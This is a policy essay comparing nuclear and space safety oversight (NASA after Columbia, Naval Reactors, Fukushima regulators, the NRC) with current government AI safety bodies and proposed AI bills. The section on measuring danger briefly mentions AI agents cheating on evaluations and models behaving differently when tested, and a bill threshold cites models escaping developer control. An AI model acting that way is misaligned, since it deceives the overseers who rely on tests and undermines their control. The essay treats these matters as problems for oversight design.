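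The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traced such failures partly to how NASA funded safety work. Shuttle managers "bought" that work from NASA's centers, so safety engineers depended for their jobs on the program they were supposed to check. One official at the Johnson Space Center had four overlapping roles and was expected to assess his own activities independently. After the shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, a presidential commission had already asked for a safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office without that authority, and in 1990 GAO found that safety staff at the centers still got most of their money from the activities they oversaw.

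During *Columbia*'s last flight, the safety staff said little. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing to see whether the foam had damaged it, but managers refused, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the pictures that might have shown it. An independent regulator can also demand proof of danger instead of proof of safety, as the NRC's inspector general thought the agency had done at Davis-Besse.

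NASA also had an outside adviser, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. In 1996 the panel reviewed a new contract that gave much of the shuttle work, including safety work, to a single company. It concluded that streamlining the program had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another team warned that cost-cutting was eroding NASA's ability to manage risk.

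The *Columbia* investigators admired Naval Reactors because it separated safety from schedules inside the organization. The fleet operated the ships within limits set by Naval Reactors, and managers responsible for cost and deadlines could not waive technical requirements. The investigators stressed that safety belonged to the engineers who owned those requirements and was not "merely relegated" to a separate office. They also liked that managers were expected to look for objections themselves if nobody disagreed with a decision. Naval Reactors had taught more than 5,000 of its people about the *Challenger* accident, while NASA had made little use of its own accidents in training.

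This makes Naval Reactors a weaker argument against separation than it first appears. It has no outside regulator, but the people who set the safety limits are not responsible for getting ships to sea on schedule.

The investigators recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority to write the shuttle's engineering standards, verify that each shuttle was ready to launch, and have sole power to grant waivers. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The journalist Graham Warwick quoted one of the investigators, Stephen Turcotte, as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The existing waivers showed why the change was needed. NASA had identified 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had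 not been reviewed in ten years.

NASA adopted the idea slowly and in a looser form. It first set up an engineering and safety center that, according to NASA (2004), did its own tests and reviews. Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005) reported that the biggest challenge for Rex Geveden, the official in charge, had been putting the technical authority fully into effect, but that any employee's concern could now reach him in two steps. That summer, seven members of the group checking NASA's progress warned in the *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* that judging the reforms one at a time could make NASA's effort look more complete than it was (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005).

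Under a new administrator, NASA soon changed the design. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describes three authorities, for engineering, safety and health, each delegated to people at several levels of the agency. The investigators had wanted a single, strong body. But NASA kept the most important financial reform. Its *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018) records a decision to maintain independent funding for the technical authorities, so programs no longer decide how much checking to pay for.

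The shuttle flew 22 more times before it retired in 2011, and every crew came home. This is weak evidence that the reforms worked, because NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a two-thirds chance of completing 22 flights without a loss.

### Japan before and after Fukushima

Private utilities owned most of Japan's reactors, and a separate government agency regulated them. But that agency, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), created in 2001, was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between NISA and the ministry's other offices, so an official who was strict with the industry might next work for someone trying to promote it. A second body outside the ministry, the Nuclear Safety Commission, reviewed NISA's work but could only advise.

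On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and a tsunami then flooded most of its backup generators. Without power for cooling, three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament appointed a commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a medical scientist, to investigate. In July 2012 the commission called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO).

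The commission found that NISA and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all the plant's power. NISA also knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this, but did not order it to do so. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC required American plants to prepare for losing large parts of their equipment. The commission thought the same measures might have prevented the accident, but NISA had not passed them on to TEPCO.

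Kurokawa's commission called the regulators' independence "a mockery" and thought that NISA's place in the ministry had made things worse. But the ministry's influence does not explain every failure. The Nuclear Safety Commission, which was outside the ministry, had told utilities years earlier that they did not need to plan for a long loss of all power, and then asked them to write the justification. Both bodies lacked expertise. Both had also assured the public for so long that the plants were safe that any strict new rule would have looked like an admission of error. Moving NISA under a different minister would not have fixed either problem.

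In September 2012 Japan replaced both bodies with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. It is attached to the environment ministry, but its five commissioners make their own decisions. The prime minister appoints them with parliament's consent. The law restricts staff from returning to the ministries that promote nuclear power, and lets the authority apply new safety standards to old reactors.

The new regulator has used its powers. In 2021 it barred TEPCO from running Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the company's largest plant, because of poor security, and kept the ban in place for more than two years. In 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because there might be an active fault under it. Judging by its behavior before 2011, NISA probably would not have done the same.

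The separation has already loosened in one respect. In 2023 Japan moved the limit on reactors' operating lives from a law administered by the nuclear regulator to one administered by the economy ministry. The regulator's commissioners agreed to the change four to one. The majority thought that how long to use nuclear power was a policy question, and that their job was to judge whether an aging reactor was still safe. That division of work is reasonable, but the dissenter, Akira Ishiwatari, objected that no new scientific finding justified the change.

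### The case for leaving safety with the operator

People who run a machine every day know things about it that an inspector does not. Harold Price and William Mitchell made this argument in 1956, and NASA's advisory panel and Japan's regulators illustrate it. But governments can pay for outside inspectors to have their own experts. The *Columbia* investigators also took as a model the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit company that checks the Air Force's rockets before launch. It has its own laboratories, about 2,200 technical staff and no schedule to meet. The investigators reported that 2.9 percent of the launches it checked failed, compared with 14.6 percent of commercial ones. Different rockets and bigger budgets probably explain some of that gap, but an outsider with this many engineers can clearly understand a complicated machine.

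A second worry is that operators will leave safety to the overseer. The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026), a private inquiry that returned to the accident ten years later, describes a "homework style" of regulation. The regulator sets tasks, the operator completes them, and everyone treats the regulator's approval as proof that the plant is safe. Nobody then has a reason to ask about dangers the rules leave out, such as a tsunami bigger than the one they specify.

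The alternative to prescribing specific tasks is to set a goal, such as preventing harm to nearby residents in an accident, and make the operator work out how to meet it. The commission's example of this approach comes from the NRC's regulations, so an outside regulator can use it. But the NRC has also prescribed tasks. Before Three Mile Island, for example, its inspectors kept to equipment labeled "safety-related." One weakness of goals is that a regulator needs more skill to judge whether an unfamiliar solution works than to check off a list.

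More checking can also make an organization harder to run. The *Columbia* investigators warned that extra layers of protection add complexity and are not always the best choice. NASA had many reviews, panels and databases, and the warning about the foam got shorter and milder as it moved up through them. An outside regulator would have added another layer and might have seen only the mild version.

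Reviews also take time. Rickover's group put the first nuclear submarine to sea less than seven years after the Navy gave him his own branch, and it had to invent much of the technology. It probably could not have moved that fast if a separate agency had needed to learn the same new science before approving each step. In an arms race, a slower program makes a country less secure. But reviews are meant to cause some delay. If someone outside the shuttle program had been able to stop flights until engineers explained why foam was coming off the fuel tank, NASA would have missed its date for the space station, and *Columbia*'s crew would probably have lived.

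### When does each arrangement work?

The table compares five overseers.

| Overseer | Separate from promotion? | Strong experts of its own? | Able to stop work? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval Reactors | No | Yes | Yes | No reactor accident reported |
| DOE's safety staff at the weapons plants before 1988 | No | No | Only through the managers they served | Reactors run for years with doubtful emergency cooling |
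| NASA's safety staff before 2003 | No | Too few | In theory | Two shuttles lost |
| NISA | On paper | No | Yes | Three meltdowns at Fukushima |
| NRC | Yes | Yes | Yes | One partial meltdown, in 1979 |

Across the cases, safety results match expertise more closely than they match separation. But five cases are too few to prove much, and hindsight affects how each one is judged. Investigators look hard for weak safety staff after an accident, and nobody has searched Naval Reactors in the same way because it has not had an accident. The civilian plants that the NRC regulates are also very different from a submarine or a shuttle.

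The cases suggest when a program can safely judge itself. Its leaders need to understand the technology better than their contractors do and stay long enough to face the consequences of their decisions. The engineers who set the limits need money and authority that do not depend on meeting a deadline. It also helps a great deal if the program's own people would be the first to suffer from an accident, and if its machines are similar enough that lessons from one apply to the rest. The weapons plants had almost none of these advantages. NASA had some, since astronauts trusted their lives to the shuttle, but the astronauts did not decide whether it was safe to launch.

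An outside regulator is the better choice when those conditions are missing or when people outside the program bear most of the risk. It still needs its own experts, staff whose careers do not depend on the promoters, and the will to impose costs. NISA had legal powers that the Board has never had, but used them less effectively than the Board has sometimes used its advice.

A legislature choosing between the two arrangements also has to consider how each might change over time. Before the Apollo program, NASA reputedly had the best safety engineering in the world. Over the following decades, budget cuts, outsourcing and its own success eroded much of that strength, but its leaders still believed they had a strong safety culture until the investigators showed otherwise. Naval Reactors could decline in the same way after a few poor directors. With no outside regulator, the Navy and the public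 might not find out until something went wrong at sea.

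## What does the nuclear record imply for government AI safety bodies?

Governments own very little of the AI they promote. Private companies build nearly all of the most capable systems, known as frontier models, and government AI safety bodies mostly test those companies' products, much as AEC staff licensed private reactors. Governments also build and buy AI for their own laboratories and armed forces. The government nuclear weapons plants are a closer comparison for that work.

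### Who both promotes AI and judges its safety?

The main American AI testing body belongs to the Commerce Department, which exists to help American business. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, the department's standards institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation," in a statement that Longterm Wiki reproduces. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence."

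NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's duties, which include testing models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and helping to ensure that the United States dominates international standards. An official who finds a serious danger in an American model therefore works for a center that must also argue against foreign rules for such models. The AEC had the same kind of conflict because Congress had written it into law. CAISSI's conflict comes from the Commerce Secretary, so a later Secretary could remove it without asking Congress.

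In June 2026 Trump gave another part of the job to the National Security Agency (NSA). Under Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA's director decides, when a developer asks, whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model," meaning one whose hacking abilities pass a classified threshold. The developer can then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it. The process is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

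The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The NSA has to assess the danger of models that are unusually good at finding security flaws, but it would also like to use them itself, because it spies on foreign computer networks.

That October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" whose other members include the vice president and the Treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Trump said its purpose was to keep America ahead of the world in AI (ABC News, 2026, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*). Clayton will also temporarily run the White House cyber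 office (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). Under the June order, the head of that office advises the NSA on which models to cover. The same official will therefore lead the effort to promote AI and help decide which models the government should examine.

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the ministry responsible for growing the country's AI industry. In February 2025, on the same day it gave the institute its current name, the ministry announced an agreement on using AI in public services with Anthropic, an American company whose models the institute tests. The institute is not a regulator and leaves the decision to release a model to the company.

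The European Commission's AI Office enforces the European Union's AI Act against companies that make general-purpose models, and also helps carry out the Commission's plans to support AI research, startups and computing centers. It is the only one of the three with a regulator's powers. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

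### How do they measure up?

In 1987 GAO listed five things an overseer of the weapons plants would need. The table applies them to the three AI bodies and also shows who appoints each body's head, how much the body can spend, and whether it can stop an AI release.

| | CAISSI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | No | No | Partly |
| Technical expertise | Partly | Yes | Partly |
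| Ability to review models as needed | No, companies volunteer | No, companies volunteer | Yes, for models on the market |
| Authority to make companies address findings | No | No | Yes |
| Public access to findings | Very little | Partly | Partly |
| Who appoints its head | Commerce Department | Technology ministry | European Commission |
| Budget | $10 million a year | About $80 million a year | Part of the Commission's budget |
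| Power to stop a release | None of its own | None | Can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |

**Independence.** CAISSI fails this test most clearly. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISSI's director was fired within days of being hired in April 2026, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The British institute has been more stable, but the minister responsible for it is also responsible for the industry's growth. The AI Office does better because EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, and a company can challenge a fine in court. This protects the office from governments that want to shield their own countries' AI companies,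 but less from the Commission's own wish to see European AI succeed.

**Expertise.** The British institute has hired more than a hundred technical staff, some from leading AI companies. CAISSI has capable people too, but its budget is about one-eighth of the British institute's. Even without adjusting for inflation, that is less than the $16 million the AEC spent on regulating civilian nuclear power in fiscal year 1971. The AI Office had more than 125 employees in 2025, but many were lawyers, economists and policy staff, and it will need more engineers to check what companies tell it.

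CAISI can test only what companies choose to show it. NIST first had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated the earlier ones to fit the Commerce Secretary's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. Britain also relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily. The EU's AI Office can require access to a model, including its source code, but the AI Act does not cover research and testing before a model goes on the market. A company could therefore use a dangerous model internally for months before the office had a clear right to examine it.

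**Authority.** Neither the American nor the British body can make a company fix a problem it finds. The Commission can tell a company to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing. But a company cannot recall a model once it has published the model's weights, or inner parameters, for anyone to download.

**Public access.** In August 2026 Congress began asking why CAISSI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely some AI systems performed. The British institute publishes research and some test results, but no law requires it to. The AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of their training data and protects their trade secrets, but it does not require the Commission to publish its evaluations.

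The American score would look better if it covered the whole government, because the Commerce Department has shown that it can stop a release. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic to keep two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from foreign nationals, and Anthropic took them offline for everyone. The company said the directive did not specify the government's security concerns (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a clear legal process based on technical facts. The department lifted the order on June 30 after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

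The episode is evidence that a promoter can stop a product, as the AEC did when it rejected reactors at Bodega Head and Malibu. But the government used a law written for exports and gave no public reasons, so outsiders cannot judge whether the danger was serious, whether 18 days was too long, or whether the review fixed anything.

The White House has also kept its testing procedure secret. It announced on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework Trump ordered in June, but it did not release the text, the testing metrics or a start date, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The text was still unreleased in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). There are good reasons to keep some tests secret. Publishing a test of hacking skills could help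 criminals, and a company could train its model to pass. But those reasons do not apply to the rules about who decides, how long a review takes and what happens if a model does badly.

### Who checks the government's own AI?

In November 2025 Trump ordered DOE to start the Genesis Mission, which is meant to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The order directs DOE to connect its laboratories' supercomputers and data, train scientific models on them, and build AI agents that can test hypotheses and run parts of experiments. Some of these laboratories also design nuclear weapons. The order makes the Secretary of Energy responsible for both the mission's progress and its security, and requires a yearly report to the President. It does not assign any outside body to judge whether the AI is safe.

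The existing nuclear overseers cover only small parts of the program. The Board oversees safety in plutonium buildings, so it could ask about an AI system that helped plan work in one, but it has no role in civilian science. The NRC has no role in either area. Congress, GAO and DOE's inspector general can investigate, but they usually do so after something has gone wrong.

The armed forces and intelligence agencies also judge their own AI. In a June 2026 memorandum, Trump told them to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff and to ensure that any AI they adopt is reliable and controllable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An agency that must certify a technology it has been told to adopt quickly will face the pressures that DOE's field offices faced in the 1980s. The Defense Department has internal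 checks. In 2023 it required senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Congress also gave the department a director of testing in 1983, who reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. But in May 2025 Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the director's staff by about half.

Europe's regulator cannot fill this gap, because the AI Act excludes AI used only for military, defense or national security purposes. The government AI programs most likely to involve weapons and secrets therefore get the least outside scrutiny, as the nuclear weapons plants did under the 1974 law.

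### The case for keeping promotion and testing together

Officials who test AI need companies to cooperate. A company may be more willing to show an unreleased model to an agency that wants it to succeed than to one that might fine it. The testers also learn faster if they work with the engineers who built the model. Harold Price and William Mitchell made the same point about reactors in 1956. At a White House event in September 2026, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support.

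Voluntary arrangements are also quick to set up. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until more than five years later. Trump's order set a 60-day deadline for the American framework. Companies also want short reviews. A May draft of the order would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed order allowed 30 days.

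A small office can also benefit from being close to power. Some people told the Associated Press that CAISSI might get more attention and money if it worked with the White House. The Navy took Hyman Rickover's safety rules seriously because he led the whole reactor program.

These are good arguments for cooperation, but they do not show that a promoter should have the last word on safety. Voluntary access is least reliable when it matters most, such as when a company is racing a competitor or suspects the testers will find something bad. Politico reported in April 2024 that several leading companies had not given the British institute the early access to models they had promised the previous November. The nuclear industry's own inspectors also worked better because a regulator backed them up, as at Peach Bottom. In September 2026 Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under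 a voluntary pact, and his administration has not said how it will check whether they comply.

The 1974 law let the NRC choose experiments for ERDA's laboratories to carry out, which suggests a compromise for AI. CAISSI could keep testing models alongside the companies, while a separate body decided what to test, published the results and judged whether a model was safe enough. Companies would probably be a little less open with CAISSI, since its findings could then cost them money. Losing some openness seems worth accepting for models that could cause a disaster, but perhaps not for the many other models.

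### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

The best-known proposal to model AI governance on nuclear governance is for international inspections. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the most powerful AI. This body could inspect AI systems, restrict how companies release them and require audits. The IAEA is an odd model for separating promotion from safety, because under its founding statute it must both promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy and check that countries are not diverting material to weapons.

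Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis replied that year in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that the model would fail partly because AI is much harder to define and track than nuclear material. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen called the caution that held back civilian nuclear power perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime, and he fears the same mistake with AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) against treating AI like a weapon that only a few should have. They think restricting it would concentrate power and leave society more fragile if a restricted system failed.

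These objections have less force against separating promotion from safety oversight. A government can separate the two functions without counting chips the way it counts uranium or limiting who may build AI, and a separate regulator can have strict or lenient rules. Andreessen's worry applies to an overcautious regulator, although the cost of American reactors had begun to rise steeply before Congress split the AEC.

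Several differences between AI and nuclear technology should change the design of an overseer, and some of them make its job easier. AI companies are privately owned, and Konisky and Teodoro's findings on public and private facilities suggest that fines and closures would work better on them than on a government plutonium plant. But companies can also lobby, hire away the regulator's staff and threaten to move abroad, so the risk of capture is greater.

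An AI overseer would have to work faster than the Board, whose ordinary process can take nearly eighteen months from a draft recommendation to a finished repair. An AI company might release several models in that time, and a report on the first would come too late to be much use. The overseer needs deadlines in days or weeks. It would also do better to examine how a company tests, secures and monitors all its models than to judge each one from scratch, much as the NRC, after Three Mile Island, paid more attention to how people ran plants.

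In the 1980s DOE relied on contractors who understood its plants better than it did, and governments now have a similar problem with AI companies. Expertise in AI is changing even faster than the models, so a government cannot hire one generation of experts and keep them for thirty years, as Naval Reactors could. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offers a partial answer by bringing in guest researchers and nonprofit groups as well as employees. According to the page, though, their purpose is to help deliver the administration's AI Action Plan, so even the recruiting combines testing with promotion.

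Measuring the danger may be the hardest problem. Suppose testers send a model 10,000 requests for help with a weapon, and it refuses them all. By the 3/*n* rule, its true failure rate on such requests is probably below 3 in 10,000. If users then send a million similar requests a month, a failure rate at that limit would mean 300 failures a month. The rule also assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones, but attackers look for requests that nobody has tested. A model may also behave differently in a test than in use, and NIST's researchers have written about AI agents that cheat on evaluations, a problem that reactors don't pose.

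Still, dangerous experiments are easier to run on AI than on reactors. Nobody wanted to melt down a full-size reactor as a test, and the AEC's most important cooling experiment ran seven years late. An AI tester can repeat a dangerous-looking experiment thousands of times in a sealed computer system, provided the system really is sealed. Poor measurement is therefore a reason to fund more testing, and also not to let the promoter decide what uncertain results mean.

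### What a regulator of AI companies needs

A regulator needs a legal right of access, and the law should specify who decides what the regulator may see. The Board's law gave that decision to the Board, yet in 2026 DOE still disputed what the Board could see. A law for AI should therefore name the most important items, such as unreleased models, internal test results and accident reports, and give companies a few days to hand them over. A five-month delay, like the one over the underground laboratory in Nevada, could last longer than an AI model stays in use.

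The right should begin before a model is ready to sell. Once a company has paid to train a model and announced a release date, it has the momentum that worried Justice Douglas in the Fermi case, and 30 days is little time to find a problem that takes months to fix. Executive Order 14409 allows earlier contact, but only if developers choose to ask about models still under development.

The regulator also needs its own engineers and the money to run its own tests. Outside laboratories can help. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department use federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to check the government's tests of AI models. The centers don't rely on AI developers for money, they have secure buildings, and they already work for the agencies involved, much as the Aerospace Corporation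 works for the Air Force. But they depend on the Defense Department, which is eager to use frontier models itself.

A regulator of companies needs the power to stop a release more than it needs a duty to publish advice. Companies do not answer to Congress as a Secretary of Energy does, and they may release a valuable product despite a bad report. The legal standard for using that power also matters, because a regulator that had to prove an AI model dangerous would face the problem that the NRC's inspector general described at Davis-Besse, with much worse data. A court could review each order quickly to protect companies from unexplained orders like the one in June 2026.

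The United States would need a new way to protect a safety body against vacancies, because the Supreme Court's 2026 decision probably lets the President dismiss a regulator's commissioners at will. Congress could still let members stay until their successors arrive, as it once did for the Board, or let staff keep inspecting and publishing when seats are empty. An agency with a single director would not need a quorum, but it could also be left without a leader, as CAISSI was.

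### What an overseer of government AI needs

Fines and closures make little sense against the Defense Department, DOE or an intelligence agency, so the Board is a better starting point than the NRC for overseeing their AI programs. Its most useful features are experts with security clearances, the right to enter facilities and read files, and a requirement that the Secretary respond publicly to formal recommendations by a deadline.

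Secretaries often accepted the Board's advice but carried it out late, so an AI version of the duty to answer should be stronger. An agency should have to state what it will change and by when, and explain each missed deadline to Congress. It should also have to answer classified advice, perhaps in responses sent to the congressional intelligence and armed services committees. This would partly address Senator Glenn's objection about secret dangers.

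An AI overseer's jurisdiction should depend on what a system can do rather than where it is. DOE has refused the Board some information because it also concerned buildings outside the Board's authority. A single AI model could serve a weapons laboratory, a university and a contractor's office at once, so a rule based on buildings would cause constant disputes.

Officials will argue about military AI, as they did about tritium, that an outsider who can stop a program may leave the country weaker than a rival. In some cases they will be right. Congress could respond by adopting the compromise it did not adopt in 1988, an overseer that can pause work unless the President overrules it.

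An outside overseer would not remove the need for strong internal engineers like those at Naval Reactors. Agencies that buy AI from companies are further from the Naval Reactors model than DOE's weapons laboratories are. These agencies need at least a few people who can test what they buy and who do not report to the person in charge of deploying it.

Boards that advise on secret programs can also lose their members. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews how American intelligence agencies fight terrorism, lost its quorum in January 2025 when Trump dismissed its three Democratic members. The Supreme Court's 2026 decision may still let Congress give advisers on government AI more protection from dismissal than regulators of AI companies.

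### How the AI bills divide the roles

In 2026 Congress was considering several ways to assign these jobs, and any bill it does not pass by January 3, 2027, will lapse. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which mainly addresses discrimination in decisions such as hiring and housing, would require companies to evaluate certain systems before using them. The Federal Trade Commission would help enforce it. The Congressional Research Service also mentions a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would set up ways to assess frontier models and test their security.

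Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. It would let the government block a model that imminently risks killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The evaluators would not need a license, and the government would have to persuade a court before blocking a model, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

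The draft's strengths are that it sets a clear threshold, gives companies a fair hearing and requires bad news to be reported quickly. But it would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. A company could not pay for a particular answer under that rule, but it might not rehire an evaluator it considers too strict. NASA's safety engineers depended on shuttle managers in a similar way before the *Columbia* accident. The draft also repeats the mistake that the inspector general saw at Davis-Besse, because the government could act only if it showed that a disaster was imminent, and not because it lacked assurance of safety.

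Safety advocates attacked the draft for such reasons, and Anthropic said it would revise the bill. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), the journalist Shakeel Hashim called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He argued that it might even make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. The Commerce Department had blocked two models in June without going to court, but it explained so little that Anthropic had reason to want a clearer process.

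Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a much stronger federal role in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to take part in a government testing program before deploying their most advanced models, or pay at least $1 million a day. This would solve the problem of voluntary access. The senators would put the program in DOE, which has nuclear weapons experts, some of the world's fastest computers and long experience keeping secrets. But DOE also runs the Genesis Mission with AI companies as partners, so it would be testing the models of companies whose help it needs.
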